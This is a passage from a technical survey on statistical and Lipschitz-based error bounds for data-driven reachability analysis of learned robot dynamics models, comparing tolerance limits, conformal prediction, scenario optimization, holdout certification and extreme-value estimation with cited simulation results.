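With 19 held-out residuals, the mean of V is 1/20, so the maximum covers 95% of future errors on average. That average is over all the held-out samples an engineer might have drawn. The engineer has only one, and its maximum may cover less than 95%. By the first formula, V exceeds 5% in 0.95¹⁹, or 38%, of samples, and smaller values in the other samples bring the mean down to 5%.

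In a report for the US National Bureau of Standards, Proschan distinguished intervals that cover a given proportion of a population on average from intervals that cover at least that proportion in a given share of repeated samples. Standard conformal prediction guarantees coverage on average. With 100 residuals and a target of 95%, it uses the fifth largest residual as the bound, and Huang and colleagues calculate that this bound covers less than 95% of future errors in 43.6% of samples.

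They checked the calculation on a simulated linear system with five state variables. They measured the largest scaled error along a whole trajectory rather than a one-step residual, but the statistics are the same. Over 1,000 repetitions, the fifth largest value fell short of 95% coverage in 44.2% of cases. The second largest, which the sample-specific formula gives, fell short in 3.7%. The stricter threshold increased the volume of the final reachable set by 27%, but by only 3% with 5,000 calibration trajectories.

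Knowing the average coverage across samples could be enough for a manufacturer who calibrates thousands of machines separately and cares only about the total number of exceedances. An engineer who verifies one controller computes a single tube from a single sample, so they need a statement about the fraction of future errors that this sample's maximum covers.

A sample-specific statement can be derived from the average alone, but this takes more data than necessary. In *Interval Predictors for Unknown Dynamical Systems*, Calafiore and Campi study models that predict an interval and choose the smallest one consistent with N observations. By leaving out one observation at a time, they show that the chance of a new observation falling outside the interval is on average at most (n + 2)/(N + 1), where n is the number of past values the model uses. They conclude that this chance is at most ε with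 confidence 1 − δ if εδ equals this fraction. The same step for a single maximum would give εδ = 1/(N + 1), so the 95/95 rule would need 399 residuals instead of 59, because the step uses only the mean of V and ignores the rest of its distribution.

Even when the certificate is correct, the bound varies from sample to sample. Pál and Makai (2013), in *Remarks on the statistical aspects of the safety analysis*, object to the 95/95 rule for this reason. They simulated 1,000 samples of 59 values from a lognormal distribution, which has a long upper tail. The maxima ranged from 22 to 132, while the distribution's 95th percentile is about 28. If an analyst repeats the procedure, the second maximum is larger than the first with probability one half. They conclude that the rule isn't repeatable, and that a safety analysis should be.

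Their simulation is consistent with the certificate. About 940 of the 1,000 maxima covered at least 95% of the distribution, close to the 952 predicted by theory. The objection does apply to anyone who treats the maximum as a fixed property of the machine, because two teams with equally good data could compute tubes of very different widths.

Pál and Makai also object that the choice of percentages is arbitrary. The same 59 values that give 95% coverage at 95% confidence also give 98% coverage at 70% confidence. This is a reason to report N with the certificate, so that readers can work out the pair of coverage and confidence they care about.

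### Four methods with the same formula

Wilks's tolerance limits are the oldest version of this result. Scenario optimization, conformal prediction and the holdout method lead to the same formula through different derivations.

Scenario optimisation solves a problem with one constraint for each sampled case. Here the problem is to minimise w subject to w being at least as large as every held-out residual, so the solution is the largest residual. With one variable to optimise, Campi and Garatti's theorem gives (1 − ε)ᴺ. If the engineer decides in advance to discard the k largest residuals, the solution is the next largest, and the theorem gives the binomial sum.

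In conformal prediction, the covered fraction for the k-th largest residual follows the Beta(N + 1 − k, k) distribution, which is Beta(N, 1) for the maximum. Computing the confidence from this distribution gives the same sum.

In the holdout method, the engineer instead fixes w first and then counts how many held-out residuals exceed it. If k of them do, the certified level is the ε at which k or fewer exceedances would have probability δ. With no exceedances, ε satisfies (1 − ε)ᴺ = δ. With k exceedances, the level is the same as if the engineer had planned to use the (k + 1)-th largest residual as w. The "sign test" that Pál and Makai recommend in place of the 95/95 rule is this method applied to a fixed safety limit.

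Fixing w first lets the engineer test the largest value for which the specification passes, which is 0.021 in the constructed example. If none of 200 held-out residuals exceeds 0.021, the engineer can certify that at most 1.5% of future residuals will. If one exceeds it, the certified level rises to 2.35%.

Dietrich, Krasowski and Arcak (2026) compare the methods, which all require i.i.d. data but differ in what the engineer decides before looking at the data. In conformal prediction, the engineer must fix the error rate in advance. If the engineer counts exceedances first and then sets the rate to match, the guarantee has to hold for all N + 1 possible counts at once, so each count is allowed a failure probability of only δ/(N + 1) rather than δ. Dietrich and colleagues write that an earlier comparison by Lin and Bansal left out this correction. The holdout method doesn't need it because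 only the count is random in that method.

With the correction, conformal prediction certifies a level only slightly higher than the holdout method does. In 50 trials on a simulated oscillator, with δ = 10⁻⁹ and 1,500 test samples, the average level was 2.26% for the holdout method and 2.80% for corrected conformal prediction. With 15,000 samples, the levels were 0.73% and 0.84%.

The same paper argues that conformal prediction and scenario optimization give identical reachable sets when their parameters match. This is true for a single threshold when the number of discards is fixed in advance, because both methods select the same residual. But the paper's formula for the matching level can't be right. For 1,500 samples and δ = 10⁻⁹ it gives about 0.0016%, while the lowest level that can be guaranteed, even using the largest residual, is 1.4%. The derivation equates the average error rate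 of conformal prediction with the guaranteed level of scenario optimization, which is a different quantity.

This difference also affects one of the paper's experiments. Both methods started from the same set and the same 1,047 samples, with a nominal error rate of 5%. Conformal prediction reduced the set's volume by 3.2 and scenario optimization by only 0.2, but the conformal guarantee was weaker. The conformal version aimed for coverage within five percentage points of 95%, so it allowed 90%, while the scenario version had to guarantee 95%. Dietrich and colleagues recommend the holdout method or scenario optimization when an engineer wants a sample-specific statement. The mathematics supports this recommendation, although conformal prediction with the threshold that Huang and colleagues use would work equally well.

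### The holdout experiments

An engineer can't use held-out data to improve the model. In *Data-Driven Reachability with Scenario Optimization and the Holdout Method*, Dietrich, Devonport and colleagues (2025) measured this trade-off on two simulated systems: the Duffing oscillator, which can behave chaotically, and a quadrotor with six state variables. They simulated 3,000 runs of each system from random starting states, fitted a set around some of the end points, and counted how many of the remaining end points fell outside it. The confidence was 1 − 10⁻⁹ throughout.

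| Runs for fitting / for testing | Certified ε, oscillator | Certified ε, quadrotor |
|---|---|---|
| 10 / 2,990 | 77.6% | 76.5% |
| 100 / 2,900 | 8.9% | 12.0% |
| 1,000 / 2,000 | 2.4% | 1.9% |
| 1,500 / 1,500 | 1.8% | 2.6% |
| 2,900 / 100 | 21.4% | 18.7% |
| 2,990 / 10 | 87.4% | 87.4% |

Fitting the set to only ten runs makes it too small, and most test runs end outside it. If only ten runs are left for testing, the set may be excellent, but ten are too few to confirm it, since the formula gives a level of only 87.4% even when none of them ends outside the set. The best results come from splitting the data roughly in half, or one third to two thirds.

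For comparison, Dietrich and colleagues applied the wait-and-judge method, which uses all 3,000 runs both to fit the set and to certify it. It derives the level from the number of runs whose removal would change the fitted set. It certified 3.5% for the oscillator and 5.1% for the quadrotor, about twice the best holdout levels or more. Refitting the set after removing each run in turn took about 22 minutes for the oscillator and 5.5 hours for the quadrotor, while the holdout method took at most 15 and 50 seconds.

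They also fitted a whole tube to a simple linear system, and counted a run as an exceedance if it left the tube at any time. Of 1,500 test runs, 138 (9.2%) did so, compared with a certified level of 14.4%. The certified level is higher because it has to hold with very high confidence.

These experiments concern sets of end states rather than one-step errors. The trade-off is different when the engineer uses the largest residual as w, because the certified level then depends only on the number of held-out transitions. Training the model on too little data makes the residuals larger, which raises w and widens the tube but leaves ε unchanged. Holding out too few transitions gives a narrow tube with a weak certificate. Dietrich and colleagues regard certificates of this kind as the strongest available without assumptions about the dynamics.

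### Reusing the held-out data

The derivation assumes that the model was fixed before anyone looked at the held-out residuals, so it no longer applies if the engineer uses those residuals to choose the model. Suppose there are ten candidate models, each with its worst 5% of errors in a different place, and 59 held-out transitions. For any one model, the chance that none of the 59 transitions falls in its worst 5% is 4.8%. The chance that this happens for at least one of the ten is about 39%, if these events are independent. When it does happen, an engineer who picks the model with the lowest maximum is likely to pick such a model, because it looks accurate when the held-out data contain none of its largest errors.

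Mirasierra and colleagues correct for this by replacing δ with δ/m, where m is the number of candidate models. The certificate then holds for all candidates at once, including whichever one is selected. With ten models, the engineer needs 104 held-out transitions instead of 59. In their own example, which uses a lower order statistic and δ = 10⁻⁶, the number rises from 2,065 to 2,407.

The correction works only if the engineer chooses the candidate models without looking at the held-out data. It fails if someone finds a large held-out residual, changes the model to remove it and tests again on the same transitions, because each new model then depends on the previous result. It is simpler to choose the model on one data set and measure w on an unused one. Fresh data are easy to generate in simulation but may take days of testing on a physical machine, so reusing the old set is tempting.

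Deleting outliers afterwards invalidates the result in a similar way. If the engineer in the constructed example deletes one residual from the bump, applying the formula to the remaining 199 gives a level of 1.5%. But w is now the second largest of 200 residuals, so the correct level would be 2.35% even if the engineer had planned from the start to discard one. If the number of deletions depended on the data, correcting for all possible counts raises the level to about 5.3%. Deciding beforehand to delete at most two would lower it to 3.0%.

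Suppose the bump is 0.04 wide instead of 0.01, so that about four of 200 draws hit it, and the engineer deletes every residual above 0.02 as a fault. The bound is then 0.02 in practically every sample. The uncorrected formula gives a level of about 1.5%, but the true V is 1.8%, so the certificate is false nearly every time despite its stated confidence of 95%.

If the sensor reports its own faults, the engineer can harmlessly exclude every transition with a fault report, provided the rule is set in advance and applies whatever the residual. The remaining transitions are still i.i.d., and the certificate applies to operation without such faults. Raising w is also harmless, because a larger bound covers at least as many future errors. Gao and colleagues rely on this when they enlarge their disturbance set each time an error during operation falls outside it. The set never shrinks, so the certificate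 for the first set remains valid for all later ones.

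## Why no finite sample bounds the error at every state

The containment theorem requires a sound bound, and a guarantee about 98.5% of future residuals doesn't provide one. On the strict view of formal verification, the largest held-out residual therefore fails as a bound. Collecting more or better data would not be enough to fix this, because data yields a sound bound only when combined with an assumption about how the error behaves between the recorded states.

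### An estimate from below

The largest of N residuals either equals the largest residual over all states or underestimates it, because the N recorded states are among them. Assif, Chatterjee and Banavar (2019), in *Scenario approach for minmax optimization with emphasis on the nonconvex case*, note the same one-sided error whenever an engineer minimises a worst-case objective and replaces the worst case with the worst of a random sample.

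The largest sampled error rarely equals the true maximum. Without its bump, the constructed example would have its largest error, 0.02, only at x = −1. A uniform draw hits that point with probability zero, so even for this harmless system the recorded maximum would be slightly too low in practically every sample. *Performance Bounds for the Scenario Approach* (Mohajerin Esfahani, Sutter and Lygeros, 2013) gives a similar example in which the solution computed from samples violates the original constraint with probability one, however many samples there are.

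Without the bump, the largest error in 200 draws would fall short of the true maximum by about 0.0001 on average, which rounding up would fix, but with the bump it can fall short by 0.23.

Assif and colleagues warn that if the sampling distribution has "holes", the largest sampled error never reflects the errors inside them. If there are no holes and the error is continuous, the largest sampled error converges to the true worst error as the number of samples N grows. But the engineer cannot tell from this when to stop sampling, because for any N the error could have a spike so narrow that most sets of N samples miss it.

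### A second system with the same data

Suppose an engineer has recorded N transitions by any method, and has a procedure that turns them into a bound w. Choose a state x* that is not among the recorded ones, and let ρ be its distance from the nearest recorded state. Define a second system

f′(x, u) = f(x, u) + h · max(0, 1 − ‖x − x*‖/ρ)

where h is a fixed displacement. The added term is a cone that peaks at x* and falls to zero at distance ρ, so it vanishes at every recorded state. Both systems would have produced the same N transitions, and the procedure returns the same w for both. But if h is longer than w plus the original error at x*, the residual of f′ at x* exceeds w. The bound is then false for f′, and nobody can tell from the data which of the two systems produced them.

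This argument holds however the engineer chose the states. Even a procedure that picks each new state based on earlier results would have picked the same states for f′, since it would have seen the same results. A safety margin doesn't help, because h can be arbitrarily large. Assuming that the dynamics are continuous or even smooth doesn't help either, since a rounded bump would work as well as a cone. *A Simple and Efficient Sampling-based Algorithm for General Reachability Analysis* (Lew, Janson and colleagues, 2021) makes the corresponding point that without a limit on how fast the dynamics can change, some reachable-set problems require arbitrarily many samples for a given accuracy.

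The constructed example contains such a pair of systems, one with the bump and one without. If all 200 draws miss the bump, both systems give the same data, but w = 0.02 is a sound bound only for the system without it.

An engineer could object that this argument places the bump after looking at the data, whereas a real machine's dynamics are fixed before the engineer draws states at random. The sample would then miss a bump only by chance. Perhaps some procedure could give a bound on the largest error that is correct in 95% of samples, whatever the machine.

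### No confidence limit on the largest error

No such procedure works for every distribution of residuals. Suppose one did, so that it takes N i.i.d. residuals and returns a finite number W that, with probability 1 − δ, is at least as large as the endpoint, the largest value a residual can take.

For any distribution F with a finite endpoint, there is a number m above that endpoint such that W is less than m in 99.9% of samples from F, because W is always finite. We can then define a second distribution, G, in which a residual is drawn from F with probability 1 − p and equals m with probability p. The endpoint of G is therefore m.

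A sample of N residuals from G contains no value m with probability (1 − p)ᴺ. It is then just a sample from F, for which W stays below m 99.9% of the time. Under G, therefore,

P(W < endpoint) ≥ 0.999 · (1 − p)ᴺ

For N = 200 and p equal to one in a million, the right-hand side is about 0.9988. The procedure therefore fails on G in more than 99.8% of samples, although it was supposed to work for every distribution. A smaller p and a larger m bring the failure rate arbitrarily close to 100%. If the procedure multiplies the recorded maximum by a thousand, or a million, the same argument holds with a larger m.

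Allowing the procedure to return infinity does not solve the problem. By the same reasoning, a valid 95% confidence bound would have to be infinite in at least 95% of samples, even when the model's errors are tiny.

Physical limits on the residual don't solve this problem. If the true and predicted states both lie in [−1, 1], no residual can exceed 2, and w = 2 is a sound bound that needs no data. But the rare value under G can be 2, so a procedure with 95% confidence would have to return 2 in at least 95% of samples, and the data would contribute almost nothing to the bound.

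Shifting one millionth of the probability changes the fraction of errors above the recorded maximum by at most one millionth, but it can make the largest possible error arbitrarily large. This is why 59 residuals are enough to show with 95% confidence that at most 5% of errors exceed the recorded maximum, while no number of residuals is enough to bound the largest possible error.

### Adding a limit on how fast the error changes

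Both arguments need an error that can rise steeply where nobody has looked. An engineer can rule this out by assuming a Lipschitz constant. Write z for a state together with an input, and E(z) = f(z) − g(z) for the model's error there. The assumption is that ‖E(z) − E(z′)‖ ≤ L‖z − z′‖ for any two points z and z′ in the domain. Let b be the largest gap, meaning the greatest distance from any point in the domain to its nearest data point. If zᵢ is the data point nearest to z, then

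‖E(z)‖ ≤ ‖E(z) − E(zᵢ)‖ + ‖E(zᵢ)‖ ≤ L·b + maxᵢ ‖E(zᵢ)‖

The error anywhere in the domain is at most the largest recorded error plus L·b. If L is correct, this bound is sound.

Knuth and colleagues illustrate the bound with a one-dimensional system on the interval from −1 to 2. The largest error at their data points is 0.1161, the largest gap is 0.3633 and L is 0.1919. The bound is therefore 0.1919 × 0.3633 + 0.1161, or about 0.186, which is 60% more than the largest recorded error. Five evenly spaced points would keep the gap within 0.3633, so bounding a slowly changing error takes very little data.

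The inequality holds at any data point, so the engineer doesn't have to hold any data out. Knuth and colleagues use the largest error on the training data. Overfitting still loosens the bound by raising L, because a model that bends sharply between its training points has an error that changes quickly. Knuth and colleagues also drop training points with unusually large errors, which is legitimate here because they shrink the domain to match and their planner keeps the robot inside it.

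In the constructed example, suppose 200 data points are spaced evenly on [−1, 1], one in the middle of each interval of length 0.01. Every state is then within 0.005 of a data point. The sides of the bump rise by 0.25 over a distance of 0.005, so L is about 50. The bump falls exactly between the points at 0.695 and 0.705, so every recorded residual is below 0.02, as in the unlucky random samples. But the bound is now 50 × 0.005 + 0.02 = 0.27, which is greater than the bump's height of 0.25.

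The engineer would get 0.27 whether or not the bump existed, since the data are the same. The bound allows for a bump in every gap between neighbouring points, so the harmless task of resting near x = 0 also fails. A finer grid of 10,000 points separates the two cases, because about 50 points lie on the bump and L·b drops to 0.005. Applying the inequality to each state and its nearest data point then gives a bound of at most about 0.025 everywhere away from the bump. With that value, the tube around 0 settles at a half-width of 0.25 and the task passes.

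Random draws are worse than a regular grid for bounding the error at every state because they cluster and leave gaps. With 200 random draws, some state is typically about 0.03 from the nearest data point, which raises the bound to about 1.5. Certifying that a bound covers a given fraction of future errors requires random draws, however, so an engineer who wants both kinds of bound may need two data sets.

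Alsmeier, Pfefferkorn and Findeisen (2026), in *Certified Neural Approximation of Robust Nonlinear Model Predictive Control*, use the inequality to work out how closely spaced the training points must be. They train a neural network to imitate a known controller and choose the permitted error ε in advance. If the network's error at the training points is at most ε₀, every state needs a training point within (ε − ε₀)/L, where L is the sum of the Lipschitz constants of the controller and the network. They can run the controller offline at any state, which an engineer can't do with a physical machine. When the true function is known, semidefinite programming, a form of convex optimisation, can also prove an error bound, as can the solver searches of Abate and colleagues.

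### How the number of samples grows

A grid with 200 points along each axis has 200ᵈ points, where d is the number of state and input dimensions combined. The table uses 0.4 seconds per transition, the time step of the robot arm in the study by Nubert and colleagues.

| Dimensions | Grid points | Recording time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 80 seconds |
| 2 | 40,000 | 4.4 hours |
| 3 | 8 million | 37 days |
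| 4 | 1.6 billion | 20 years |
| 12 | 4 × 10²⁷ | 5 × 10¹⁹ years |

The arm has twelve dimensions: four joint angles, four velocities and four commanded accelerations. The constructed example needs samples along only one dimension because its error doesn't depend on the input. An engineer who didn't know that would have to sample the input too, which would take 40,000 points instead of 200.

Random sampling with a certificate seems to avoid the grid, since Mohajerin Esfahani and colleagues show how to turn the certified fraction into a worst-case bound if L is known. If the residual were more than w + L·r at some state, it would exceed w throughout the ball of radius r around that state. If every such ball has probability at least g(r), and the certified probability of a residual above w is at most ε, then g(r) can't be more than ε. The residual is therefore at most w + L·g⁻¹(ε) everywhere.

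In the constructed example, the least probable balls are at the ends of the interval, where half the ball lies outside, so g(r) = r/2. With 200 random draws, ε is 1.5% at 95% confidence, so r = 0.03 and the worst-case bound is 0.02 + 50 × 0.03, or about 1.5. The evenly spaced points gave a bound of 0.27, with no confidence level. Matching that bound would take about 1,200 random draws.

In d dimensions, g(r) shrinks like rᵈ, so the required number of samples again grows exponentially. Mohajerin Esfahani and colleagues suspected that this was inherent in the problem. Dietrich and colleagues, in their paper on the holdout method, confirm it with a short construction. Take a ball of radius 1 in d dimensions and a residual shaped like a cone with slope L, whose tip rises to a height γ above w. The residual exceeds w only within a distance γ/L of the tip, which is a fraction (γ/L)ᵈ of the ball's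 volume. If a certificate allows a fraction ε, the cone can therefore be as high as

γ = L·ε^(1/d)

For ε = 1.5%, this is 0.015L in one dimension but about 0.5L in six. Lowering ε to one in a million still leaves 0.1L in six dimensions. Since ε shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/N, keeping the excess below γ takes about (L/γ)ᵈ samples.

Choosing the points deliberately doesn't avoid the need for this many samples. Dietrich and colleagues cite a classical result from optimization theory that any algorithm needs about (L/γ)ᵈ evaluations in the worst case. An engineer who knows L could take enough random samples to extend the bound from all but at most a fraction ε of states to every state, but a grid of about the same size would do this without needing a confidence level. Dietrich and colleagues therefore see little benefit in the random samples, and they consider either method rarely worthwhile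 when a probabilistic guarantee is acceptable.

Skipping the one-step model and estimating the reachable set directly from simulated end states doesn't help either. Liu, Tabbara and colleagues (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Sampling-Based Reachability*, consider every method that sees only independently drawn end states. They prove that, in the worst case, the number of samples must grow at least like

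(e^(μT)·R / 2r)ⁿ

up to logarithmic factors and two constants that describe the sampling and the shape of the starting set. Here n is the number of state variables, R the size of the starting set, r the required accuracy, T the time horizon and μ a limit on the rate at which neighbouring trajectories separate. The quantity in brackets exceeds 8 wherever the theorem applies, so six state variables already mean hundreds of thousands of samples. If μ is 1 per second, each further second multiplies the requirement by e⁶, or about 400. If trajectories converge, μ is negative and the requirement falls as the horizon grows.

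Sharp corners in the starting set further increase the number of samples needed. The tip of a 15° corner fills only 1/24 of a small disc around it, while a smooth edge fills about half, so uniform samples land near the tip about a twelfth as often. A set estimate can therefore miss very little probability and still be far from the true set, and the missing part may contain the states where the machine hits something.

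An experiment by Assif and colleagues shows how random samples cover a space more sparsely as the number of parameters grows. They choose a decision to minimise the worst-case cost over uncertain parameters, each between −1 and 1. At the best decision, the worst case occurs when every parameter is 0, and the true cost is 0. With 20 parameters and a million random samples, the average error was still 0.25, on a cost that ranges from −1 to 1, because a random point has only about a one-in-a-million chance of having all 20 coordinates within 0.5 of zero. With 50 parameters, the error was about 0.5.

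The lower bounds are for the hardest function with a given L, and a real error function may be easier to bound. If the arm's mismatch depended only on the four commanded accelerations, the grid would need four dimensions instead of twelve. But that is a further assumption about the dynamics, and it can't be proved from finite data either.

### Padded sampling

The idea behind the L·b allowance also works for whole reachable sets. In *Sampling-based Reachability Analysis*, Lew and Pavone (2020) draw starting states, inputs and disturbances at random, simulate each combination, and take the convex hull of the end states, the smallest convex set that contains them. If the true reachable set is convex, the hull lies inside it, so it can be too small, as the largest residual can. Lew and Pavone point out that enlarging the hull in proportion to the Lipschitz constant and the distance between samples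 makes it an outer bound.

Lew and colleagues work out how many samples a given amount of padding requires. Let L now be the Lipschitz constant of the map from starting states to end states, and let ε be the padding. Cover the boundary of the starting set with D balls of radius ε/(2L). If every ball contains at least one sample, each boundary point is within ε/L of a sample, and its end state is within ε of a simulated one. If each ball has probability at least Λ, the chance that M samples leave some ball empty is at most

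D·(1 − Λ)ᴹ

Otherwise, the padded hull contains the entire reachable set if the boundary of the reachable set comes from the boundary of the starting set. The computer then needs to sample only the starting set's boundary, which has one dimension fewer than the set.

In one test, on a linear system with two state variables and a small neural network as controller, 1,400 samples are enough for a padding of 0.02 with probability at least 99.99%, assuming L = 1. Generating that many samples takes little compute, but the calculation is for a system that a computer can simulate. For a learned model, the padding doesn't cover the model's own error.

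### Noise without a finite bound

Gaussian noise is unbounded, so the largest recorded error keeps growing as samples are added. If the model is perfect and the noise has standard deviation σ, the largest of 200 residuals is typically about 2.9σ, the largest of 20,000 about 4.1σ and the largest of two million about 5.1σ. When Assif and colleagues switched from parameters drawn from a cube to Gaussian parameters in their experiment, the error after a million samples rose from 0.25 to 0.45 in 20 dimensions, and from about 0.5 to 1.3 in 50.

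Assuming a Lipschitz constant doesn't help with noisy dynamics, because noise can make the error differ between two points however close they are. Knuth and colleagues assume deterministic dynamics, and mention that two transitions with the same state and input but different next states would make their estimate of the Lipschitz constant infinite. Denser data make the estimate worse. If noise can shift each error by 0.001 either way, two points 0.0001 apart can show a slope of 20 even where the true error is constant.

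The usual remedy is to assume that the noise is bounded. Alsmeier and colleagues do this and add the noise bound to the bound on the approximation error. The assumption is reasonable for a physical machine, since no gust of wind or motor fault has unlimited force, and the Gaussian curve is only an approximation. But the physical limit is usually far above anything in the recordings, and a tube that allows for it at every step may be too wide to use. An engineer can get a narrower tube by cutting the Gaussian off at 4σ, but the noise can still exceed that cutoff with some probability.

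### Where the Lipschitz constant comes from

An engineer who relies on L still depends on an unproven number. The steepest slope between recorded points is a lower estimate of L, just as the largest residual is a lower estimate of the worst error, and both estimates are too low for the second system, which produces the same data. In the constructed example, the errors at the 200 evenly spaced points lie on a straight line with a slope of about 0.012. Using that slope as L gives a bound of 0.02 instead of 0.27, so the engineer again approves the unsafe controller.

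Lew and Pavone write that precise Lipschitz constants are rarely available when engineers control a machine from data, and that estimates from samples aren't guaranteed to be upper bounds. Knuth and colleagues estimate the Lipschitz constant statistically, so their bound holds only with a chosen probability. Alsmeier and colleagues allow numerical estimates, such as finite differences. Their controller can also switch abruptly between regions, so the nearest training point must lie in the same region as the state, and they concede that closely spaced training points alone don't ensure this. The certification claimed in their title depends on these conditions.

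Still, the error's Lipschitz constant L is often easier to defend than a direct bound on the error. L is at most the sum of the Lipschitz constants of the true dynamics and the model. Software can compute an upper bound on the model's constant from the network's weights, though for large networks the computation is slow or the bound is loose. The constant of the true dynamics has to come from knowledge of the machine, such as its masses, joint stiffness and motor limits. For example, someone who has inspected the carriage's rail may be able to bound the steepness of a burr without knowing where one is. For a walking robot, no finite L exists, because the velocity of a foot jumps when it hits the ground.

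A wrong L matters less as the data get denser. If the engineer assumes L′ when the true constant is L, the bound is too low by at most (L − L′)·b. With 10,000 evenly spaced points in the constructed example, even L′ = 0 would make it at most 0.005 too low. Adding a fixed margin to the largest residual doesn't have this advantage. But the advantage depends on having enough samples to make b small, which is impractical in the robot arm's twelve dimensions, so the bound there depends almost entirely on the assumed L.

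## Extreme-value estimates of the largest possible error

The largest recorded residual and the steepest recorded slope are usually below their true maximums. Statisticians use extreme-value theory to estimate the shortfall from the spacing of the largest values in the sample. Suppose residuals are spread evenly between zero and an unknown limit. With 200 residuals, the average gap between neighbouring values is about 1/200 of the limit, and the gap between the largest value and the limit is about the same. An engineer whose largest residual is 0.0199 can therefore add one gap and estimate the limit as 0.0200. If the largest residuals are far apart instead, the limit is probably well above the recorded maximum, and there may be no limit.

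A certificate based on the recorded maximum allows a fraction of future errors to exceed w. Extreme-value methods instead estimate the endpoint of the error distribution, which is the smallest value that no error exceeds. If the error is continuous and the sampling can reach every part of the domain, the endpoint is the largest error at any state, so a bound at or above it would be sound.

### The limit theorem

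Let Mₙ be the largest of n i.i.d. residuals. The Fisher–Tippett–Gnedenko theorem describes the rescaled maximum (Mₙ − bₙ)/aₙ, where aₙ > 0 and bₙ are numbers that depend on n. If they can be chosen so that the distribution of the rescaled maximum approaches a limit as n grows, and the limit is not concentrated on a single value, then it has the form

G(y) = exp(−[1 + ξ(y − μ)/σ]^(−1/ξ))

wherever the square bracket is positive. This is the generalised extreme-value distribution, with location μ, scale σ and shape ξ. For ξ = 0 the formula becomes exp(−exp(−(y − μ)/σ)). The sign of ξ separates three types:

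| Type | Shape ξ | Example of residuals | Endpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse Weibull | negative | evenly spread up to a limit | finite |
| Gumbel | zero | Gaussian noise | usually infinite |
| Fréchet | positive | tail that falls like a power | infinite |

The theorem resembles the central limit theorem, under which averages tend toward a Gaussian distribution whatever the distribution of the individual values. The engineer doesn't need to know the distribution of the residuals, only that the rescaled maximum has a limiting distribution. Most textbook distributions meet this condition, but some, such as the Poisson, do not.

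When ξ is negative, the upper endpoint is y = μ − σ/ξ, where the term in square brackets reaches zero. For example, μ = 1, σ = 0.1 and ξ = −0.5 give an endpoint of 1.2.

Many papers instead write the reverse Weibull type as exp(−((γ − y)/α)^β) for y below γ. The location parameter γ in this form is the endpoint, which equals μ − σ/ξ in the general form. The general form's location parameter μ is a typical value of the maximum, and about 63% of maxima exceed it. An engineer who mistakes μ for the endpoint would use a bound that the largest error in most batches of data exceeds.

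### From batches to a bound

Knuth and colleagues give the algorithm in the form that later robot studies follow:

1. Draw many batches of independent samples and keep only the largest value from each batch.
2. Fit a reverse Weibull distribution to these maxima by maximum likelihood, which gives an estimate of γ and its standard error.
3. Compare the fitted distribution with the observed maxima using a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between their cumulative curves. Stop if the test rejects the fit at the 5% level.
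4. Otherwise, add a multiple of the standard error to the estimate of γ and use the sum as the bound. For 97.5% confidence the multiple is 1.96.

Each batch must be large for the limit theorem to apply, and the fit needs many batches to be precise. With 200 residuals, the engineer could form ten batches of 20, but ten batches are few for fitting three parameters.

A common variant uses every residual above a high threshold t instead of only the largest in each batch, so it keeps large residuals that aren't the largest in their batch. Under the same condition as before, the amounts by which residuals exceed t approximately follow a generalised Pareto distribution with the same ξ and its own scale σₜ. For negative ξ, the endpoint is t − σₜ/ξ. The engineer has to choose t instead of a batch size. If t is too low, the approximation is poor, and if it is too high, few residuals remain to fit the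 distribution.

### Estimating the Lipschitz constant of the error

Knuth and colleagues apply the algorithm to slopes rather than to the residuals themselves. Each slope is the difference between the errors at two random points, divided by the distance between the points. The largest possible slope is the error's Lipschitz constant L, which they use to allow for gaps between data points. Their controller also uses two Lipschitz constants of the learned model. They estimate each of the three constants at 97.5% confidence, so all three estimates hold with probability 0.975³, or about 93%.

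They tested the method on simulated, noise-free systems:

| System | Samples for estimating L | Upper limit for L | Error bound | Runs | Largest tracking error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two state variables | 1,000 | 0.118 | 0.215 | 70 | 0.199 |
| Quadrotor | 1,000,000 | 0.216 | 0.134 | 100 | about 0.01 |
| Seven-joint arm | 275 | 0.088 | 0.111 | 25 | 0.038 |
| Same arm, avoiding a table | 1,696 | 0.166 | 0.111 | 20 | 0.107 |

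These runs test the bound more directly than the hardware runs of Nubert and colleagues. The controller chooses each input so that, according to the model, the robot returns to its planned path in one step. Any remaining distance from the path is therefore the model's error at that step. No error exceeded its bound, but in the last test the largest error came within 4% of the bound after only 20 runs.

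The estimate for the arm in the third row uses very little data. The domain has 14 dimensions (seven joint angles and seven inputs), but the 275 points form only 137 pairs with no points in common. Grouping these pairs into batches of ten would leave 13 maxima for the fit. Reusing points in several pairs would give more slopes, but the theorem requires independent slopes, and these would not be independent.

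### Robots with fewer inputs than state variables

The one-step controller needs at least as many inputs as state variables, which excludes cars and most aircraft. Chou, Ozay and Berenson removed this restriction in *Model Error Propagation via Learned Contraction Metrics for Safe Feedback Motion Planning* (2021) by using a contraction-based controller, which makes neighbouring trajectories approach each other at a known rate under the learned model. This convergence limits how far model errors can push the robot from its path.

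Their error bound varies from place to place. To bound the error at a given point, they take the error recorded at each training point, add L times the distance between the two points, and use the smallest sum. They estimate L and several constants of the controller with extreme-value theory. Only L requires new data from the machine, because the other constants depend on learned functions, which a computer can evaluate at any number of points.

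They also planned with the average training error, and with the largest training error as a single bound everywhere. The latter is close to using the largest held-out error. In the comparison below, all planners kept their plans within the trusted domain near the data.

| Simulated task | Planning problems | Estimated L: left the tube | Largest error: no plan found | Largest error: left the tube | Average error: left the tube |
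|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 50 | 0 | 19 | 0 | 6 |
| Quadrotor | 65 | 0 | 65 | none to run | 14 |
| Dragging a rope | 10 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 10 |

As a bound, the largest training error was too high for the quadrotor, where it ruled out every plan, and too low for the rope, where six of ten runs left the tube. The rope has 22 state variables, and its training data came from three demonstrations and random variations around them, so larger errors could easily occur between the recorded points. A bound based on L grows with the distance from the data, which may explain why it did better on both tasks.

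The estimate of L was reliable only in the region the samples came from. When Chou and colleagues let the planner leave the trusted domain but kept the same estimate, the system left its tube in 43 of 50 car runs, all 65 quadrotor runs and 9 of 10 rope runs.

### Bounding the residual on noisy robots

Slopes can't be used to bound the error when the dynamics are noisy, because the Lipschitz constant L is then infinite. *Statistical Safety and Robustness Guarantees for Feedback Motion Planning* (Knuth, Chou and colleagues, 2022) therefore applies extreme-value theory to the residual itself.

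They first train a network w(x, u) to predict how large the error in each coordinate can be at a given state and input. On validation data, they then compute by how much the actual error exceeds this prediction, taking the worst coordinate:

Z = maxₖ (|error in coordinate k| − wₖ(x, u))

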